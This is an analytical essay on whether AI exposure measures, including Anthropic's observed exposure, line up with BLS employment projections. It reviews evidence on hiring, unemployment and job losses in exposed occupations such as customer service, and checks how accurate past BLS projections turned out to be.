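Massenkoff and McCrory say that the correlation "provides some validation" for their measure, observed exposure, because labor market analysts derived the projections independently. But the projections and the measure both draw on Eloundou's ratings. *Projecting AI Impacts on Employment*, a presentation by BLS's projections staff, reports that the staff used Felten's scores, and later Eloundou's, to identify the occupations AI was most likely to affect, and then concentrated their research on those occupations. Eloundou's ratings also affect observed exposure, since a task rated 0 cannot count toward it, however often people use Claude for that task.

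This matters most for occupations with low scores. BLS staff had less reason to research how AI would affect these occupations, so they were less likely to find grounds for lowering the occupations' staffing shares. If the early ratings omitted something that AI can do, the projection and the observed exposure score could both omit it too. Agreement between the two is therefore weak evidence that AI will not affect those occupations.

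The shared source probably doesn't account for the whole correlation, though. Staff used the scores to decide which occupations to study, and their research could then find that AI would raise or lower demand. In the same presentation, BLS says AI could increase demand for some computer occupations. For example, AI-assisted code may be less secure, which would create work for software testers and information security analysts. If Eloundou's ratings alone had produced the correlation, they should correlate with projected growth by themselves, but Massenkoff and McCrory found that they do not. The correlation appears only when the researchers add data on how people use Claude. BLS released the 2024–34 projections in 2025, before Massenkoff and McCrory had published their measure.

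A comparison with later rounds of projections would be harder to interpret. The Bureau of Labor Statistics says that estimates of AI exposure helped its staff set research priorities, and Anthropic's measure is now one of the five sources for the bureau's exposure categories.

Older automation could also produce a correlation, even if the projections and the exposure measure had nothing in common. BLS notes in the presentation that automation has been reducing demand for many business and office occupations for years, and it expects AI to speed this up in some of them. Claude is good at much of the same work, so the most exposed clerical jobs might have had weak projections even without recent advances in AI. Researchers could test this by comparing observed exposure with BLS projections from before ChatGPT. If the correlation were just as strong there, it would provide little information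 about AI.

Even a fully independent projection would be a limited test of an exposure measure, because a projection is only an estimate. Massenkoff and McCrory point out that past BLS projections got the direction of change right but added little to a simple extrapolation of earlier trends. A better test is whether the measure identifies the workers whose job prospects actually change.

### Unemployment and hiring in exposed occupations

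Massenkoff and McCrory first compared unemployment among the most exposed quarter of workers with unemployment among the 30 percent whose observed exposure is zero. They used the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the US unemployment rate. Since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, unemployment has risen slightly more in the exposed group, but the difference is indistinguishable from zero. Their method could detect a difference of roughly one percentage point, so it would have picked up a doubling of unemployment among the most exposed workers from 3 to 6 percent, but it could easily miss a difference of less than a point.

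They found stronger evidence of a change in hiring. Among people aged 22 to 25, the rate of starting new jobs in highly exposed occupations was on average 14 percent lower after ChatGPT's release than in 2022. The rate for unexposed occupations stayed at about 2 percent a month, and workers over 25 showed no similar fall. The 14 percent drop is only just statistically significant, and surveys often record job changes inaccurately. Some of the young people who were not hired may have stayed in their existing jobs, found work in other occupations or gone back to school.

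The finding is in line with *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), which used payroll data and found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed occupations fell by 16 percent relative to less exposed ones. Slower hiring of young people does not necessarily raise the unemployment rate of exposed occupations, because the survey assigns unemployed people to their previous occupation, and many new entrants have none.

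Yin and Ogut used Census Bureau survey data from 2015 to 2024 to test for a wider effect on employment. With Anthropic's measure, a one-standard-deviation increase in exposure was associated with a 0.14 percentage point fall in employment after 2022. Reweighting to the workforce reduced this to 0.01 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. With Microsoft's measure, the fall was 0.19 points, or 0.11 points after reweighting. For six of the ten versions of exposure they tried, employment in more and less exposed occupations was already following different trends before 2022, so AI may not have caused the remaining differences.

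## What has happened to these jobs and how past projections fared

The most detailed counts of these jobs come from OEWS, the BLS employer survey. BLS published the May 2025 estimates on 15 May 2026 in *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026). The number of customer service representatives fell by 130,180, or 4.8 percent, in one year.

That is close to the loss of 153,700 jobs that BLS had projected for the whole decade from 2024 to 2034. In August 2026, BLS started from the lower count and projected a further decline of 5.3 percent by 2035, or about half a percent a year. If the occupation instead kept shrinking by 4.8 percent a year, it would lose 39 percent of its jobs in ten years.

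### Employment in the occupations linked to AI

Bloomberg looked at a wider group of 18 occupations that BLS had cited in a November 2024 article as examples of jobs it expected AI to affect. According to the Daily Herald's *US is starting to see heavy job losses*, a reprint of the Bloomberg story, employment in the group fell 0.2 percent between May 2024 and May 2025, while total employment rose 0.8 percent. The group has about 10 million jobs, so the net loss was about 20,000. Rapid growth in the number of medical secretaries offset most of the losses elsewhere in the group. Employment in the other 17 occupations fell 1.6 percent, after also falling the year before. It fell by 31,030 among general secretaries and by 28,670 among sales representatives for nontechnical goods.

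BLS has projected growth for medical secretaries because of demand for healthcare, although Gizmodo's *American Jobs with AI Exposure Really Are Starting to Disappear, Data Show* treats their growth as a mistake by BLS. Their number has grown surprisingly fast, however. Dividing BLS's projected job gains by its projected growth rates gives about 840,000 medical secretaries in 2024 and 980,000 in 2025, an increase of about a sixth in one year. BLS had projected 4.2 percent for the decade. Hiring probably doesn't explain all of the increase. Employers may previously have reported some of these workers under other titles, such as general secretary, in which case part of the loss among general secretaries would only be a change of title.

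The list of 18 also leaves out claims adjusters, auto damage appraisers and medical transcriptionists, though it includes models and sales engineers. The same division gives about 357,000 jobs for claims adjusters in 2024 and 375,000 in 2025, so the occupation apparently grew by about 5 percent even though BLS expects AI to automate much of its work. Medical transcriptionist jobs fell from about 45,000 to 42,000.

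The labor economist Gad Levanon compared the May 2025 data with scores of occupations' exposure to AI. Clerical and sales jobs had fallen sharply, while growth had sped up in much of professional and managerial work. Much professional work scores at least as high as clerical work on Felten's and Eloundou's exposure measures, and one of the two measures was positively correlated with job growth (+0.28). The BLS projections fit this pattern better than the scores do, because they show office jobs shrinking and professions growing.

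### Other explanations for the losses

OEWS is poorly suited to measuring change over a single year. To get enough responses for small occupations and areas, BLS combines the current May survey with earlier ones, and it surveys the largest establishments only about once every three years. A large call center that answered in 2023 may not report its staffing again until 2026. BLS acknowledges that this method "limits the usefulness of OEWS data for time series analysis." The California Employment Development Department's *OEWS Wages* discourages comparisons between periods altogether.

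The household survey shows the fall in customer service jobs happening earlier. *Employed full time*, a series in the St. Louis Fed's FRED database, covers only full-time employees. It shows 2,157,000 representatives in 2023, 1,936,000 in 2024 and 1,928,000 in 2025, a drop of 10 percent in 2024 and almost none in 2025. OEWS includes older responses, so it may be showing a loss that had mostly happened earlier. The household series also rose by almost 300,000 between 2021 and 2023, so part of the later fall could be employers reversing their post-pandemic hiring.

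Several of the other occupations were shrinking long before ChatGPT. Between 1999 and 2018, employment fell by 80 percent for word processors and typists, 66 percent for data entry keyers, 64 percent for credit authorizers and 45 percent for medical transcriptionists, according to Michael Handel's *Growth trends for selected occupations considered at risk from automation*, a July 2022 article for the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Handel attributes the declines in typing and data entry to personal computers and digital data capture.

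Employment of credit authorizers fell 26.2 percent in the three years after May 2022, the steepest fall among the 18 occupations. That is 9.6 percent a year, compared with 5.2 percent a year from 1999 to 2018. AI may have sped up a decline that was already well under way.

The number of customer service representatives rose by 32 percent between 2008 and 2018, even as companies moved more of the work abroad. AI is a plausible reason for the later reversal of this growth, but so are further offshoring and the self-service apps that BLS describes in its *Handbook*.

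The Bloomberg story cites Goldman Sachs economists, who found that job openings had fallen below their pre-pandemic level in occupations where AI can substitute for workers, and had fallen more gradually where AI assists workers or where exposure is lower. This is limited evidence of AI's effect because it still compares occupations by exposure, and older software was often already reducing the clerical jobs that AI could take over. To isolate AI's effect, researchers would need to know which call centers or insurers adopted it, and compare their staffing with that of similar employers that didn't.

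More recent figures cover only broad groups of occupations. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Table A-13. Employed and unemployed people by occupation, not seasonally adjusted*, total employment in March 2026 was 0.4 percent lower than a year earlier, while employment in management and professional occupations was almost unchanged at 72.0 million. So nearly all of the fall was in other occupations, but these include construction and factory jobs as well as office jobs.

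### How earlier projections turned out

BLS correctly projected a decline in jobs for photographic process workers, whom digital cameras were replacing, but greatly underestimated its size. The projected decline of 23.6 percent would have left about 66,000 of the 86,300 jobs in 2004. Only 28,800 remained in 2014, so BLS had projected about a third of the loss. By 2023 there were 9,200.

The bureau's caution worked better for truck drivers. In *How Accurate Are Long-Run Employment Projections?*, Atalay (2020) notes that Google cofounder Sergey Brin predicted in 2012 that autonomous cars would be widely available within five years. Lowering the projection for truck drivers based on such predictions would have been a mistake, since their employment kept growing. According to Machovec and colleagues, autonomous trucks had not meaningfully affected employment as of early 2025.

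People were already buying digital cameras, while self-driving trucks were still in development. Customer service chatbots and transcription software are more like the cameras, because companies already use them.

In a broader test, Handel compared BLS's 2008–18 projections for 27 occupations with what happened. Well-known works on automation had used these occupations as examples of jobs at risk. The table shows some of them.

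| Occupation | Projected change, 2008–18 | Actual change, 2008–18 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpreters and translators | +22.2% | +49.4% |
| Customer service representatives | +17.7% | +32.0% |
| Personal financial advisors | +30.1% | +30.4% |
| Paralegals | +26.3% | +13.7% |
| Heavy-truck drivers | +12.9% | +8.9% |
| Loan officers | +10.1% | −3.5% |
| Journalists | −6.3% | −28.3% |
| Computer programmers | −2.9% | −41.3% |
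| Telemarketers | −11.1% | −50.9% |
| All the cited occupations together | +7.8% | +7.5% |
| All jobs in the economy | +10.1% | +6.6% |

Total employment in the cited occupations was very close to the projection, but only because large errors canceled out. The ten occupations that earlier computing had affected little, such as truck drivers and interpreters, grew by 13.9 percent, against a projected 8.7 percent. The other 17, including most of the office and sales jobs, grew by 2.7 percent instead of 7.1 percent. Part of that shortfall reflects the whole economy, which also grew more slowly than BLS had projected.

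Handel concludes that the record gives no reason to think BLS systematically underestimates job losses. The results for the six occupations it projected to shrink partly support this conclusion. Programmers, journalists and telemarketers lost far more jobs than projected, but welders lost fewer, and farmworkers and freight laborers gained jobs. AI was probably not the main cause of the biggest misses. BLS researchers attributed the fall in telemarketing mostly to "do not call" registries and caller ID, and cited offshoring as the main reason for the decline they projected for programmers after 2019.

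The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Projections Evaluation* for 2014–24 reports that the agency correctly projected whether an occupational group would grow or shrink 86 percent of the time. That is only slightly better than the 82 percent it would have achieved by projecting growth for every group, since 18 of the 22 major groups grew.

A harder test is to compare BLS's projections with a simple model in which each occupation keeps its share of total employment. BLS came closer for 475 detailed occupations and the simple model for 345. The errors in employment shares add up to 19.6 percentage points for BLS and 21.1 for the simple model, so BLS's total error was about 7 percent lower. BLS had a larger advantage in office and administrative support, with an error of 1.44 points against 2.07. Because the simple model assumes no change in share, its error equals the actual change.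 These figures therefore imply that BLS underestimated the group's decline, as it did with the photographic workers, projecting a fall of only about 0.6 points when the share fell by 2.07.

A model with constant shares is easy to outperform when an occupation has been declining for years. *How predictable is job destruction?*, a 2025 working paper by Maxim Massenkoff, uses a tougher comparison, past trends. It checks the outlooks that BLS published from the 1940s to the 1990s against later employment. According to *Which jobs are future-proofed?*, a 2026 episode of NPR's *The Indicator from Planet Money* in which Massenkoff discussed the work, the third of occupations with the best outlook grew by 57 percent over two decades, and the third with the worst outlook grew by 12 percent. Existing trends accounted for much of the outlooks' predictive power, but the outlooks did slightly better when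 Massenkoff compared the two directly.

Some of this evidence concerns methods that BLS no longer uses. Before 1960, BLS based its outlooks mainly on informed judgment, according to *The quality of BLS projections* (Rosenthal, 1999). Rosenthal, who ran the projections office, found that BLS had projected broad occupational trends fairly accurately but that its accuracy had not improved over time, so the later methods were not clearly better.

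Judgment could add most when an occupation's employment trend is about to change, because past trends are least useful then. In the 1940s BLS wrongly judged that the decline in telegraph operators would probably be too gradual to cause heavy, prolonged layoffs. It did better with customer service. Extrapolating the strong growth of 2008–18 would have shown more growth, but BLS projected a 2.0 percent decline for 2019–29. Employment fell from about 3.0 million in 2019 to about 2.7 million in 2025, roughly a tenth, with four years of the decade still to go. BLS was again right about the direction, but the decline it projected has so far been much too small. It could not have anticipated the pandemic, however.

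### The dispute over the pace of change

Critics argue that BLS will underestimate AI's effect on jobs because it assumes that technology will keep changing them at its historical pace. Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, who estimated that 47 percent of US jobs were at risk of automation between 2010 and 2030, have argued that the projections lag behind technology. More recently, Song, Brand and colleagues argue in *AI-Accelerated Occupational Decline and the Mobility Trap* that disruption from AI is unfolding faster than earlier shifts. They ask whether workers can escape it by changing occupations or will end up with lower wages and worse prospects.

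The historical pace of change may also be a low baseline. In *Technological Disruption in the Labor Market*, Deming, Ong and Summers measured changes in the structure of US employment since 1880 and found that 1990 to 2017 was less disruptive than any earlier period. Projections based on the recent past therefore assume that an unusually calm period will continue. A return to the pace of earlier periods might be enough to make that assumption wrong, even if AI's effects are not unprecedented.

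BLS replies that job displacement "tends to take longer than technologists typically expect," as Machovec and colleagues put it. Handel's article gives several examples, including a 2016 forecast by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, of a poor outlook for radiology jobs over the next five to ten years. Ten years later, BLS still projects growth for radiologists. Handel also shows that very steep declines have been unusual. An occupation that shrinks by about a quarter each decade loses nearly half its jobs in 20 years, and only 15 percent of occupations, with 9 percent of jobs, shrank that fast between 1999 and 2018.

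Someone can expect AI to advance quickly and still agree with BLS about jobs. On Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub*, one forecaster expects AI to change the economy faster than almost anything before it, but thinks adoption and job displacement could be surprisingly slow. The pace probably depends on the occupation. In jobs like paralegal work, AI spreads as individual workers start using it. Customer service could change faster, because a company can give all its customers a chatbot at once, whether or not its representatives use AI.

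The Bureau of Labor Statistics also replies that it issues new projections every year. This can correct mistakes quickly. The projected loss for general secretaries, for example, nearly quadrupled in a single round. For customer service representatives, however, the latest revision lowered the starting point but barely changed the projected rate of decline. BLS has good reason not to extrapolate from one year of OEWS data, especially when the household survey shows almost no loss in 2025. But if employment keeps falling quickly and BLS keeps projecting a decline of about 5 percent from each new starting point, its employment projections will be too high every year.
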